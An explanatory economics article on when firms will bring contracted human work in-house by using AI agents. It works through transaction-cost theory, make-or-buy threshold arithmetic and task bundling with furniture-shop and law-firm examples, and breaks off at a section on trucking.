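# When Firms Will Replace Contracted Human Labor with In-House AI Agents

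## Why firms contract work out, and what an in-house AI agent is

Contracted labor is human work that a firm buys from people who are not its employees, including freelancers, agencies, outsourcing companies, and professional firms such as law and accounting practices. Economists call the choice between doing a task inside the firm and buying it the make-or-buy decision. These choices set the firm boundary, which is the line between the work a firm does itself and the work it buys. AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They let firms do work they used to buy, which favors bringing work in-house, but they also make outside suppliers cheaper and easier to manage, which favors contracting.

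An online furniture shop might buy 200 product descriptions a month from a freelance writer at $15 each. Once AI can draft a passable description, there are four possible outcomes. The shop can set up an agent that reads each manufacturer's specification sheet, drafts the text, checks the dimensions against the product database and loads the page, while someone on staff approves the result. A marketing employee can write the descriptions with an AI tool in a few hours a week, alongside other duties. The freelancer, or a cheaper rival, can use the same tool and charge $5 each. The arrangement can also stay as it is, perhaps because $3,000 a month is too little to be worth a manager's time, or because the freelancer catches mistakes that nobody on staff wants to look for.

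Only the in-house agent and the employee with AI move the firm boundary. In those cases the shop internalizes the task, moving it from an outside supplier into the firm. When the freelancer cuts the price to $5, each description may take far fewer human hours, but the shop still buys it from outside. The evidence is therefore hard to interpret. If the shop's monthly spending on freelancers falls from $3,000 to $1,000, an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell whether the shop took most of the work inside or found a cheaper seller.

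### The forms of contracted labor and their scale

A freelancer who writes descriptions sells a small task and may know nothing about the client beyond the brief. A company that runs a retailer's payroll sells a whole process, signs a multi-year contract, and comes to know the client's systems better than most of the client's own staff. Several other arrangements fall between these two.

| Form | What the firm buys | Usual contract | Knowledge of the client | US workers, main job, July 2023 |
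|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer or other independent contractor | A piece of work or a batch | Days to months, often renewed | Slight at first, more with repeat work | 11.9 million |
| Temporary help agency | Hours of a person's time | Days to months | What the worker picks up on the job | 945,000 |
| Contract firm, such as a supplier of guards | A staffed function, usually on the client's premises | Months to years | Good knowledge of one site | 862,000 |
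| Outsourcing company | A whole process, such as payroll or customer support | Years | Deep knowledge of systems and rules | No separate count |
| Professional firm or creative agency | Advice, a legal matter, a campaign | One project at a time, sometimes within a relationship of decades | Deep knowledge of the client's history | No separate count |

The head counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), which draws on a survey of about 60,000 US households. The three groups total about 13.7 million people, or 8.5% of US employment. Independent contractors rose from 6.9% of workers in May 2017 to 7.4% in July 2023, while temporary agency workers fell from 0.9% to 0.6%. Another 1.9 million people worked as independent contractors in a second job. These figures predate capable agents, so they serve as a baseline.

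The count includes many independent contractors whose work agents are ill-suited to take over, because they do physical work or sell to households, and it leaves out much of the contracted work that agents might do. The share of workers who are independent contractors is highest in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (28.1%), where much of the work happens on a screen, but personal care (19.7%), construction and extraction (15.1%) and building cleaning (13.2%) come next. The contract-firm category covers only people who usually serve one client at a time at that client's place of business. It excludes a call-center worker who answers for five brands from an employer's own office, as well as an associate at a law firm. The survey counts both as ordinary employees of their own companies, although from the client's side their work is contracted labor.

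The survey also found that 54.8% of temporary agency workers did not expect their job to last or described it as temporary, compared with 22.5% of workers from contract firms and 4.1% of independent contractors. Freelancers' individual contracts may be short, but their businesses usually last. A writer who serves the same shop for three years learns things about it that aren't written in any single contract, and this knowledge matters a great deal in the theory.

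### What using a market costs

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist, even though market prices can coordinate who produces what, because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out who sells the work and at what price, then negotiate and sign a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, and include the cost of enforcing the contract.

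Employment replaces the series of contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, in return for pay. Coase thought this was most valuable when the buyer cannot say in advance what it will want. The furniture shop may know in March that it will need writing done in June, but not whether it will need product descriptions, a recall notice or replies to angry reviews. An employee can switch between these on request, while a freelancer needs a new brief and probably a new price.

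Coase argued that one enormous firm does not do everything because organizing work inside a firm also costs something, and costs more as the firm takes on more. Managers make more mistakes, and the tasks become more varied and more spread out. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

*Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, an essay in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, uses payroll to show how that margin can shift. A factory that wanted to outsource its payroll in 1937 had to look up contractors in the phone book, ask about their reputations, and have their staff visit to collect each worker's hours. Using its own payroll office down the hall was far easier. By 2007 the factory could do all of this online, so a specialist company became the easier choice. The essay offers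 this as a story rather than as evidence, but it follows Coase's reasoning.

Better technology can favor either buying work or doing it in-house. Coase observed in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. His example was the telephone, which lets a manager supervise a distant branch and also lets a buyer call a distant supplier.

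AI agents raise the same difficulty. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. It predicts that if agents do these tasks well, firms' make-or-buy decisions will shift significantly. The paper leaves out the cost of producing goods and services, however, and production is most of the cost of product descriptions. The shop could use an agent to find a better freelancer, but it could also have an agent write the text.

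Agents might even make markets more expensive to use. Noahpinion notes that software that can vet a payroll contractor can also invent one, with a website, reviewers and a false history. If telling real suppliers from fake ones is expensive, firms have a reason to keep work in-house. The supporting example is a BBC report on foreign sellers who used AI-generated images to pose as family-run British shops. Those sellers fooled consumers, but the example doesn't show that they could fool a corporate purchasing department, so the argument remains a conjecture.

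### When a supplier becomes hard to replace

An economist can explain any arrangement after the fact by citing some transaction cost. Oliver Williamson, who turned Coase's question into testable theory, conceded this in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). He argued that a transaction cost matters to the firm's boundary only if it differs between the market and the firm. By the same test, an AI agent that halves the cost of a task both inside and outside the firm won't necessarily change what the firm contracts out.

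Williamson's theory starts from a presumption in favor of buying. In *Transaction-Cost Economics*, Williamson (1979) explained that an outside supplier will normally be cheaper when transaction costs are negligible, because it works at a larger scale and can pool demand from clients whose busy periods fall at different times. For example, a writer with ten clients can work for the others when a furniture client has little work.

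The presumption no longer holds when there is investment specific to one relationship, meaning equipment or knowledge that is worth much less anywhere else. Suppose the freelancer has learned the shop's house style, its returns policy, and which manufacturers misstate their measurements. Many writers could have competed for the first contract, but a year later none of them can match the freelancer without learning the same things, and the freelancer cannot sell that knowledge to anyone else. The shop and the freelancer now depend on each other, and each can hold up the other, meaning demand better terms because the other has nowhere equally good to go.

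Suppose the writer would need 40 hours to learn the catalogue thoroughly, and could earn $1,000 from other work in that time. Suppose also that this knowledge would raise the shop's profit by $1,600 over the year. Together the two would be $600 better off. But once the writer has spent the hours, the shop can renegotiate the price. If they split the $1,600 evenly, the writer receives $800 for $1,000 worth of time. A writer who expects this won't learn the catalogue, and the two miss out on the $600. A long contract could in principle protect the writer, but nobody can list in advance everything the two may need to settle, so they may still have to haggle over what it leaves out.

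Williamson classified transactions by uncertainty, by how often they recur, and by how specific the investments are to the transaction. Recurrence matters because a special arrangement has set-up costs, and a firm recovers them only if it uses the arrangement repeatedly. An agent also has set-up costs, because the firm must write its instructions, connect it to the data it needs and test its output. The firm may recover those costs if the agent writes 200 product descriptions a month, but not if it handles a lawsuit that comes once in ten years.

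Specific knowledge is also hard to write down. Williamson repeated a story from the philosopher Michael Polanyi about a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary, which failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. A shop that wants to replace its freelancer with an agent may face a smaller version of this problem, since much of what the freelancer knows about the catalogue is not written down. Generic work is easy to buy and, for the same reason, easy to hand to an agent, but work that depends on years of familiarity with one client is harder to bring in-house, even when the client very much wants to stop depending on the supplier.

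### Ownership and incentives

This account overlooks that hiring the freelancer does not make them less self-interested, and that an employee who knows the catalogue can threaten to quit. Grossman and Hart (1986) raised this objection to both Coase and Williamson in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They argued that bringing a supplier in-house does not by itself give a company new information, because it can audit an outside supplier just as it can audit a subsidiary.

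In their theory, the change is in who decides the things that the contract leaves open. They define ownership of an asset as the right to make those decisions. Their simplest example is a publisher that has contracted with a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't cover, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

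In the model behind this, two managers sign a contract, and each then chooses how much to invest in the relationship. The contract cannot specify these investments because they are too complex to describe or no court could verify them. Later, when the questions the contract left open have become clear, the managers bargain over them. Bargaining costs nothing in the model, so they always agree on the efficient course, including the extra print run. But the owner of the press can refuse the run, and so gets a larger share of the gain. The other manager foresees this and invests less. Buying out a supplier therefore gives the buyer more reason to invest and the supplier's manager less, and the best pattern of ownership is the one that does the least harm overall. This explains why integration has costs as well as benefits, which Grossman and Hart thought earlier theories had failed to do.

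Their longer example, insurance sales, applies well to AI. An independent insurance agent owns the client list, while the company owns the list used by an agent on its staff. For the furniture shop, the equivalent assets are the style guide, the product data, the record of past corrections and the instructions for the software. A shop that holds these can change writers or models without starting again. If a marketing agency holds them, the shop must bargain for or rebuild them.

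Paying by the piece creates a separate problem when a job has several parts. The shop can easily count descriptions but cannot easily tell how carefully the writer checked each measurement. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that rewarding one part of a job more strongly draws attention away from the others, and that employment can therefore work better than independent contracting. A writer paid $15 per description has more reason to rush the measurements than a writer on salary. In *The Firm as an Incentive System*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994) argued that strong performance pay, workers' ownership of their tools, and freedom from direct control support one another and so tend to occur together. This combination is typical of freelancers but not of employees.

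An AI agent earns no wage, but using one still costs a firm money. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that developers could design agents that never shirk, which would make much of firms' current monitoring unnecessary. But they also compare training an agent to writing a contract. Developers cannot spell out everything they want, just as the shop and its freelancer cannot, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimizing. An agent may write fluent descriptions but get the height of a table wrong. The shop then saves on incentives but has to pay checking costs, the costs of finding out whether finished work is good enough to use.

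Raith, of the University of Rochester, gives these later theories less weight. In Raith's model of the choice between employees and contractors, multiple tasks and the ownership of important assets matter much less than the literature has suggested, while key ideas of transaction-cost economics survive. If that is right, the costs that Coase and Williamson described are better guides to what agents will do. These are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms, and depending on someone hard to replace.

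### What makes an agent in-house

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent from ordinary software with the example of an economist who needs a literature review. A search engine for academic papers retrieves articles, and the economist does the reasoning. An agent such as Google's Deep Research takes an instruction in plain language, decides what to search for, reads what it finds, searches again and delivers a report. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh gave the examples of OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, which handled multi-step programming tasks. By late 2026, agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their results on other paid work are uneven.

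An in-house AI agent is one that the firm itself directs, checks and answers for, even if the firm rents the underlying model. A furniture shop, for example, will almost never train its own model. It will rent one from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or subscribe to a product that another company has built on such a model.

The emphasis on direction comes from Coase, who tested his theory against the English law of his day. An employer had the right to tell a worker what to do and how to do it, whereas an independent contractor managed the work and owed only the result. A shop that writes the agent's instructions, rewrites them when the returns policy changes, and can stop a job halfway is in the employer's position. Its own staff decide whether a description is good enough to publish. If the page gives the wrong weight limit for a bunk bed, the shop has no outside writer or agency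 to pass the complaint to, though how courts divide the liability is a separate matter. Renting the machinery does not change this. Coase mentioned weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry who could rent power and workroom space and get looms and yarn on credit while still doing the weaving themselves.

The same model can power an in-house agent or an outside supplier's service. If a marketing agency runs it and delivers finished descriptions, the shop is buying from an outside supplier that uses AI. The same is true if a software company sets up a customer-service agent, monitors its quality and charges for each query it resolves, even if no human touches the query. An agent that a sales platform offers its merchants is harder to classify. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, since the venue supplies them, and contrast them with agents that users bring along and control.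 A merchant may type the requests while the platform decides how the agent behaves and which options it favors. Coase admitted that no hard line separates a firm from a market relationship, because the degree of direction can vary, and these agents fall in the gray area.

Grossman and Hart define a firm by the assets it owns, so by their definition a rented agent is not fully in-house. The shop owns its instructions and data, but the provider owns the model and keeps the right to decide whatever the rental contract leaves open, which may include when to retire a version or how to change the model's behavior. The shop has brought the writing inside but taken on a new outside supplier. Its exposure to hold-up depends on how hard it is to switch providers. If the instructions and test cases work about as well with a rival's model, the provider has little leverage. If the shop has built everything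 inside one vendor's tools and cannot take its data out, it now depends on a much larger company instead of one freelancer.

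## Economic models of whether AI agents bring work inside the firm

Much of the cost of running an in-house agent is the same whether it handles ten jobs a year or ten thousand, so the make-or-buy decision depends heavily on how much of the work a firm needs. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) turns this into a simple rule. The authors work for micro1, which publishes benchmarks of legal AI. They built their model to study law firms and their clients, but the arithmetic applies to any recurring task.

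### The threshold rule

Suppose a furniture chain pays an outside law firm to review its contracts with manufacturers. Let q be the number of reviews it needs in a year, p the outside price of each, and c the cost of each review if the chain does the work itself. F is the yearly cost of keeping the capability in-house, which for Zhang and colleagues covers the necessary knowledge, oversight and coordination. Buying the reviews costs qp a year, and doing them inside costs F + qc. Internalizing saves money when

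F + qc < qp, which rearranges to q > F / (p − c).

The chain saves p − c on each review it brings inside, and it needs enough reviews for the total savings to cover the fixed cost F. If the outside price p is no higher than the internal unit cost c, no volume of reviews will cover F.

The table works through invented figures for two chains, one that needs 150 reviews a year and one that needs 250.

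| Situation | F | c | p | Threshold | 150 reviews: inside / bought | 250 reviews: inside / bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $200 | $500 | 200 | $90,000 / $75,000 | $110,000 / $125,000 |
| AI cuts the chain's own costs | $45,000 | $50 | $500 | 100 | $52,500 / $75,000 | $57,500 / $125,000 |
| The law firm then cuts its price | $45,000 | $50 | $200 | 300 | $52,500 / $30,000 | $57,500 / $50,000 |

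Before AI, the smaller chain buys its reviews from the law firm and the larger one does them in-house. When AI cuts internal costs, both chains do their reviews in-house. When the law firm responds by charging $200, both buy from it. The larger chain therefore ends up outsourcing work it used to do in-house, even though AI has cut its own costs by almost half.

The outcome depends on how far the price falls. At $275 the threshold would return to its original level of 200, so work moves inside the firm at any price above that and outside at any price below it. More generally, the threshold falls if F shrinks by a larger percentage than the gap between p and c. In the last row, F has fallen by 25%, but the gap has fallen by 50%, from $300 to $150. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI's net effect on the firm boundary is ambiguous because AI can lower F, p and c.

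Their rule applies to a category of work, such as routine contract reviews, not to a whole legal department. The chain can bring the reviews inside and still hire the law firm for a lawsuit. Bringing work inside also need not change employment figures, since the lawyers already on staff may be able to handle the extra work.

The rule also treats volume as fixed, but cheap agents may increase it. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make many tasks worth doing that nobody would have attempted before. A chain that used to send out 150 contracts a year for review and sign the rest unread might want 350 reviewed once each review costs little, which would exceed even the threshold of 300.

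### Whether outside suppliers become easier to use or harder to trust

For a buyer, p includes both the invoice and the cost of the time the chain's own staff spend finding a law firm, agreeing terms and chasing late work. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut these staff costs, which favors buying if nothing else changes. If agents save $50 of staff time on each outside review, p in the example's first row falls from $500 to $450 and the threshold rises from 200 reviews to 240.

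Shahidi and colleagues think agents will spread first in markets that already rely on human intermediaries or large matching platforms, such as the freelance marketplace Upwork. An agent could compare thousands of freelancers' profiles there instead of the handful that a person hiring would read. The researchers expect firms to first add agents to existing ways of working, then move people toward judgment and oversight, and only later redesign whole processes around agents that deal with other agents. The biggest changes in what firms buy would presumably come late in that sequence.

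But sellers can use agents too. Shahidi and colleagues point out that easy applications have already congested the job market, with many firms reporting several times as many applicants as in earlier years. They also warn that AI help makes proposals, listings and reviews look alike and hides how much effort went into them. A buyer who used to read eight distinct bids may face 300 similar ones and could spend more on choosing a supplier.

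In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a stronger case for markets. They expect many firms to stop doing specialized work themselves and send it to a competitive market of narrow AI agents run by other companies. These firms would be "headless" in the software engineer's sense, meaning that the part a user sees is separate from the part that does the work, with a thin layer of shared standards between them. Both authors founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for such firms, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

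Klein and Wieczorek's argument concerns how coordination costs, the costs of fitting separate pieces of work together, grow as a firm uses more suppliers. If every supplier's system needs its own connection to every other, n suppliers need n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 45 for ten suppliers and 1,225 for fifty. If every supplier instead connects once to a common standard, n suppliers need n connections. Their example of such a standard is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced for linking AI systems to outside tools and data.

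That leaves the work of checking results, which grows with the number of tasks. Klein and Wieczorek split the checking cost of a task into two parts. If k suppliers contribute to the task, and s is the share of them whose work has to agree, the cost is

b·k^γ + d·s·k²,

where b and d are constants. The left-hand term covers checks on each supplier's work alone. They assume that γ is below one, because a firm can reuse the same tests from task to task. The right-hand term covers consistency between suppliers, and it grows with the square of k because each pair may need reconciling.

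One agent can write the text of a product page while another retouches the photographs, and the shop can check the two separately. But when a customer places an order, the stock record, the payment and the delivery booking must all match. If b and d are $1, γ is 0.5 and s is 0.1, a task costs $3.60 to check with four suppliers and $29.60 with sixteen, and $25.60 of the larger figure comes from consistency. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their prediction fails for financial ledgers and safety-critical systems, where almost everything has to agree. They think it holds best in research, analytics and content, where the results are documents that someone can review.

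They state the breaking point as the case in which s grows in proportion to the number of suppliers. Because s is a share, it cannot exceed one, so it cannot grow that way for long. But the worry remains, since even a small constant share makes checking expensive once a task involves enough suppliers. The assumption about γ matters more, and they acknowledge that they assert it without deriving it. Their evidence so far is anecdotal, such as reports that developers can add a new tool through the common standard with little work. They propose testing whether, in a mature market of this kind, adding the fiftieth supplier costs about as much as adding the fifth, and whether coordination cost per task stays roughly level as the number of suppliers grows.

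A more serious gap is that the model never compares using suppliers with doing the work in-house. It only compares two ways of connecting separate suppliers. A furniture chain can use the same protocol to connect an in-house agent to its own stock system and customer records. By Williamson's test, if a cost falls equally inside and outside the firm, the firm has no reason to change which work it does itself.

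Klein and Wieczorek also set out how work might become centralized again. A company that controls identity checks, reputation scores or the routing of tasks could become a gatekeeper and charge for access. Interfaces that keep rearranging themselves could wear users out. The cost of mistakes sets a minimum price for high-stakes tasks, however cheap computing becomes. For example, a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss adds $200 to the cost of a task that may need $1 of computing. Mid-sized firms could survive by selling accountability for work that agents carry out. Klein and Wieczorek worry most about a gatekeeper that also takes on liability, because it would in effect be a large integrated firm.

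In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that open standards offer little protection against gatekeepers. A general-purpose agent that customers already use can reach a specialist's service through an open protocol, but the agent's developer can still build a substitute or change which service the agent tries first. A market that begins with hundreds of small suppliers could end with a few large ones. The furniture chain would still buy from outside, but perhaps not at a competitive price.

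Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, describes how p could rise instead. Besides the danger of fake suppliers, he notes that AI suppliers may change over time. A human contractor's skills and character change slowly, so a good experience this year is decent evidence about next year. No one has yet shown that agents can keep the same goals and abilities through a business relationship that lasts months or years. A buyer may then have to establish trust repeatedly, which Smith compares to Bitcoin, a system that uses huge amounts of electricity to verify every payment without a bank. If checking outsiders became that expensive, companies would probably grow so that they could keep more work among parties they already trust. Smith presents this as a possibility, and expects one-person businesses to flourish wherever long-term trust matters little.

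The threshold rule can account for this argument by including vetting costs. Let V be the yearly cost of vetting an outside supplier and re-vetting it as its agents change. Buying then costs V + qp, and the threshold becomes (F − V)/(p − c). In the table's last row, a V of $15,000 lowers the threshold from 300 reviews to 200. If V exceeds F while p is still above c, the chain should do the work itself at any volume.

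But an in-house agent usually runs on a rented model, and that model changes too. The argument supports using an in-house agent only to the extent that the firm can handle those changes better than changes made by a supplier. It often can, because it can choose when to adopt a new version, rerun its own test cases and read the agent's logs. A supplier may not let clients do any of this, but it can offer a warranty that a court can enforce. Bitcoin is designed to work without such institutions, so the comparison probably overstates what ordinary companies would have to spend.

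Shahidi and colleagues' case for markets and the opposite case that Smith raises therefore differ over p, specifically the part that the supplier never receives. If agents are better at finding and supervising suppliers than at impersonating them, p falls and firms buy more. But p rises, and firms do more themselves, if deception and inconsistency grow faster than the tools for detecting them improve. Neither case uses measurements of purchases between businesses.

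### Whether specialists keep their cost advantage

A different argument concerns F. A specialist learns a body of knowledge once and uses it for many clients, so each client pays only a small part of the cost of learning. The economics columnist Soumaya Keynes (2026), in *هل ينهي الذكاء الاصطناعي قروناً من «التخصص»؟* (roughly, "Will AI end centuries of specialization?"), reports that watchmaking in Britain, a single trade in 1550, had split two hundred years later into dozens, including watch engravers, watch gilders and makers of watch springs, and that trades divided fastest as markets grew. Keynes also cites a study of Swedish occupations from 1880 to 2019, which found that jobs that owed a lot to the division of labor made up about 60% of employment between 1990 and 2019, while jobs tied closely to a new technology made up about a third.

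Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks AI could reverse the trend. According to Zhang and colleagues, his paper *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization* (2026), written for the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, argues that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift production toward their clients. In Keynes's account of the argument, AI may make difficult specialties so easy to use that clients can do the work themselves for less than it costs to coordinate with outside experts. Keynes imagines a columnist who builds a website alone instead of hiring a freelance engineer. Garicano told Keynes's readers that such a shift, if it happens, would be unlike anything in the history of earlier technologies.

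In the threshold rule, this lowers F, the chain's fixed cost. Suppose AI supplies so much of the knowledge that F drops from $60,000 to $6,000, while c stays at $200 and p at $500. The threshold then drops from 200 reviews a year to 20. A large company with thousands of contracts gains little, because it was already far above the threshold. The change matters most to firms that need reviews only occasionally, which buy from specialists because they can't keep one busy.

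Keynes offers suggestive evidence. According to OpenAI's data, about 17% of work-related messages concern tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's. But a marketing manager who asks a chatbot about a contract may be using it instead of an outside lawyer, instead of a colleague in the legal department, or for a question that would otherwise have gone unasked. Contracted work moves inside the firm only in the first case.

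Klein and Wieczorek expect F to rise in many fields because knowledge goes out of date. If a new regulation takes 100 hours to understand and build into the review process, a specialist with 200 clients spends half an hour per client, but a firm that does its own reviews spends the full 100 hours. They argue that this difference will push work out to specialists in law, medicine, compliance and software, where knowledge changes fast. In logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, where knowledge changes slowly, they expect AI to help large integrated firms.

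The disagreement with Garicano depends on who pays to keep F's knowledge current. If the developer of a general model keeps it up to date, or the model can look up the new regulation itself, subscribers share the cost and F can stay low even in a fast-changing field. If the change affects the chain's own instructions, test cases and exceptions, the chain has to update them itself. Klein and Wieczorek themselves give an argument for the first possibility. They note that AI coding tools have made it cheap to build narrow software for a temporary need and then throw it away, which weakens the old case for buying from a specialist vendor.

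Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated the value of sharing development costs. They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that it might affect. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts to learn how accurate a system would have to be at each task, and ran experiments on training models to estimate what that accuracy would cost. When each firm has to cover development costs from its own labor savings, automation is worthwhile for only about 11% of these tasks, measured by pay. The share rises sharply when one system serves every firm that performs the task.

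An outside supplier can spread one system over many clients, but a firm can also share that system by renting it and running it as an in-house agent. The finding therefore supports internalizing when the rented model is accurate enough as delivered. When it isn't, someone must pay for extra data and training, and outside suppliers regain their advantage. Li and colleagues think many tasks need this extra data and training, though their estimates come from image recognition and may not carry over to work with text.

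Hydari and Muzaffar add a cost they call rule debt, which is easy to miss when a firm sets up its first agent. It is the future burden of maintaining and answering for business rules that have moved out of controlled software and into prompts and agent instructions. For example, a shop that puts its returns policy into five sets of instructions may update only four of them when the policy changes. F can look small in the year a firm adopts an agent and grow every year after. The idea is plausible, but Hydari and Muzaffar, one of whom works at an AI company, recommend that vendors of specialized AI products use it as a selling point.

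Other forces lower F. Once a chain has staff to manage agents, a secure way to give agents access to its data, and routines for testing them, it can use these for other kinds of work too. Suppose $30,000 of its $45,000 fixed cost can be shared. After the chain has internalized contract reviews, the next category adds $15,000 in fixed cost. At a price of $200 and a unit cost of $50, the threshold for that category is 100 units instead of 300. Firms might then internalize little work for some years and a lot soon afterward, but the rule does not show this because it takes one category at a time.

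AI may also make a bigger firm easier to run. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models AI systems that lower coordination costs within organizations and let each manager supervise more people. Klein and Wieczorek describe an older version of the idea, Williamson's 1967 model, in which some control is lost at every level of management. If each level passes on 90% of what top managers intended, four levels preserve about 66% of it. If AI reporting raises that share to 98%, four levels preserve about 92%, and the firm can take on more work before its size becomes a disadvantage. Klein and Wieczorek accept this mechanism but think falling market costs will outweigh it where knowledge changes quickly. Their model and Farach's therefore differ on whether AI reduces the coordination costs in F and c more than those in p.

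### The gap between the outside price and the internal cost

A law firm and its client can rent the same model at about the same price, so it isn't obvious that either will have lower unit costs. Much depends on the work the model fails to finish. Li and colleagues find that good accuracy is often cheap but near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so the lowest-cost arrangement frequently leaves people to handle the remainder. They expect this arrangement to last rather than give way to full automation.

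The $50 internal cost in the earlier table could arise if the agent costs $10 per review and fails on one contract in ten, which a lawyer then has to redo for $400. Those failures add an average of $40 per review. If the agent fails on two in ten, c rises to $90, and at an outside price of $200 the threshold rises from 300 reviews a year to 409. A supplier whose experienced staff can fix each failure for $200 has an average cost of $30 at the lower failure rate, before overheads and profit. These figures leave out the cost of finding out which contracts the agent got wrong.

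Suppliers may not pass their savings on, either. If many freelancers offer the same service and all have the same tools, competition should push p down toward their costs. A firm with a strong reputation has more freedom to set its price, and Zhang and colleagues show that AI could even lead it to charge more. In their model, a premium law firm charges the same price whether or not clients allow AI on the work, and clients are less sensitive to price when they forbid it. When a cheaper competitor uses AI to improve its service, it takes mostly the price-sensitive work. The premium firm's remaining clients are less likely to leave over a price increase, so its most profitable price rises.

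If the premium firm does not use AI itself, its best markup over cost is one divided by the average price sensitivity of its remaining work. Suppose a $1 price increase loses the firm 1% of its price-sensitive work and 0.2% of the rest. If it sells equal amounts of each, the average sensitivity is 0.6% and the best markup is about $167. If price-sensitive work is only a fifth of its sales, the average sensitivity is 0.36% and the best markup is about $278.

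In Zhang and colleagues' model, some suppliers may not raise their prices. The model assumes, without a test, that clients who forbid AI are less price-sensitive, and if the premium firm also adopts AI, its lower costs put downward pressure on its price. The result still matters for the make-or-buy decision because p is high on work that clients are reluctant to entrust to AI. A high p should encourage a client to do the work itself, but an in-house agent is no use for this work, so the client may keep paying the supplier. Routine work moves from an expensive supplier to a cheaper one rather than into the client firm. Zhang and colleagues' data on American lawyers show no clear shift of legal jobs toward client firms since 2022.

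This result and Garicano's argument rest on different assumptions about the gap between p and c. A lower F will bring in work that suppliers can also do with AI only if p stays well above c. If cheaper suppliers push p down as fast as AI lowers c, clients may keep buying even though they could now do the work themselves.

### Weak and strong bundles of tasks

The threshold rule assumes that a firm can hand over a whole category of work, but most jobs mix tasks that are hard to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies a job made up of two tasks. AI can either assist with one task while a person does both, or perform one alone while a person does the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. In a weak bundle this cost is low, so AI takes over a task and the job shrinks. In a strong bundle AI makes the worker better at the job, but the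 worker still does both tasks.

In a simplified example, an accounts clerk enters invoices and calls suppliers about the odd ones. Entering an invoice costs $6 of the clerk's time, and an agent could do it for $1. If the clerk can handle the odd cases without having entered them, at an average extra cost of $2 per invoice, the firm saves $3 per invoice by splitting the work. If the clerk notices the odd cases only by entering the invoices, and reconstructing the background costs $8 per invoice, the firm does better by keeping the tasks together and giving the clerk an AI tool. The agent enters invoices equally well in both cases.

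Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk in a Princeton webinar series, lists what can hold a job's bundle of tasks together. The tasks may have to happen in step with one another, doing one may teach the worker something useful for another, or the employer may be able to measure only their combined result. Garicano's example is radiology, which is hiring at record levels and is among the best-paid specialties, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI can do a task without a person the autonomy threshold, which is higher for messier jobs. He compares AI below the threshold to cruise control and AI above it to a self-driving car.

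Contracted work looks like a natural weak bundle because the firm has already separated it from its employees' jobs. When the furniture shop hired a freelancer to write product descriptions, it wrote a brief, set a format and a price, and assigned someone on staff to accept or reject the result. An agent needs much the same things. A task that employees have done for years may have stayed with them because separating it from their other work would be expensive. Contracted tasks should therefore be easier to automate, on average, than employees' tasks that are equally hard for AI.

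This inference is reasonable for piecework but much weaker for larger contracts. A company that outsources its payroll separates payroll from its own employees' jobs, but the tasks within payroll remain just as tightly bundled. The supplier's staff still chase missing timesheets, interpret tax rules and explain deductions to angry workers, and an error on a payslip could come from any of those steps. The tasks in a lawsuit run entirely by an outside law firm are also tightly bundled. A long relationship can also turn a weak bundle into a strong one, as when the shop's freelancer starts catching manufacturers' mistakes. An agent that works only from the brief won't catch them, because the brief never included that task.

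The client's ability to judge each delivery on its own is therefore more informative than the existence of a contract. Hydari and Muzaffar use a similar test when they advise vendors that a service sold separately should be easy to verify and that responsibility for it should be easy to transfer. Product descriptions mostly meet both conditions. Payroll meets neither, and legal advice often meets neither, especially when the client went outside because nobody on staff had the expertise to do or check the work. Garicano said in the talk that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, so the comparison between contracted and employed work remains an inference from the model.

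Even a clean separation does not determine who will run the agent. A good brief and a file of past deliveries lower F, because the furniture shop can use them as instructions and test cases for its own agent. They also lower p by making it easy to get a quote from another supplier. Suppose the brief and file cut F from $45,000 to $30,000 for a task with a unit cost of $50 and an outside price of $200. The threshold falls from 300 units to 200. If a rival supplier then uses the same brief to offer the work for $150, the threshold returns to 300.

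## What earlier information technology did to outsourcing

Theory alone cannot settle whether AI agents will lead firms to outsource more work or less. Earlier information technology also made work cheaper both to organize inside a firm and to buy from outside, and economists have measured the effects. The most detailed evidence comes from American trucking, where one version of a device led firms to bring work in-house and another version led them to outsource more.

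### Own trucks or hired carriers

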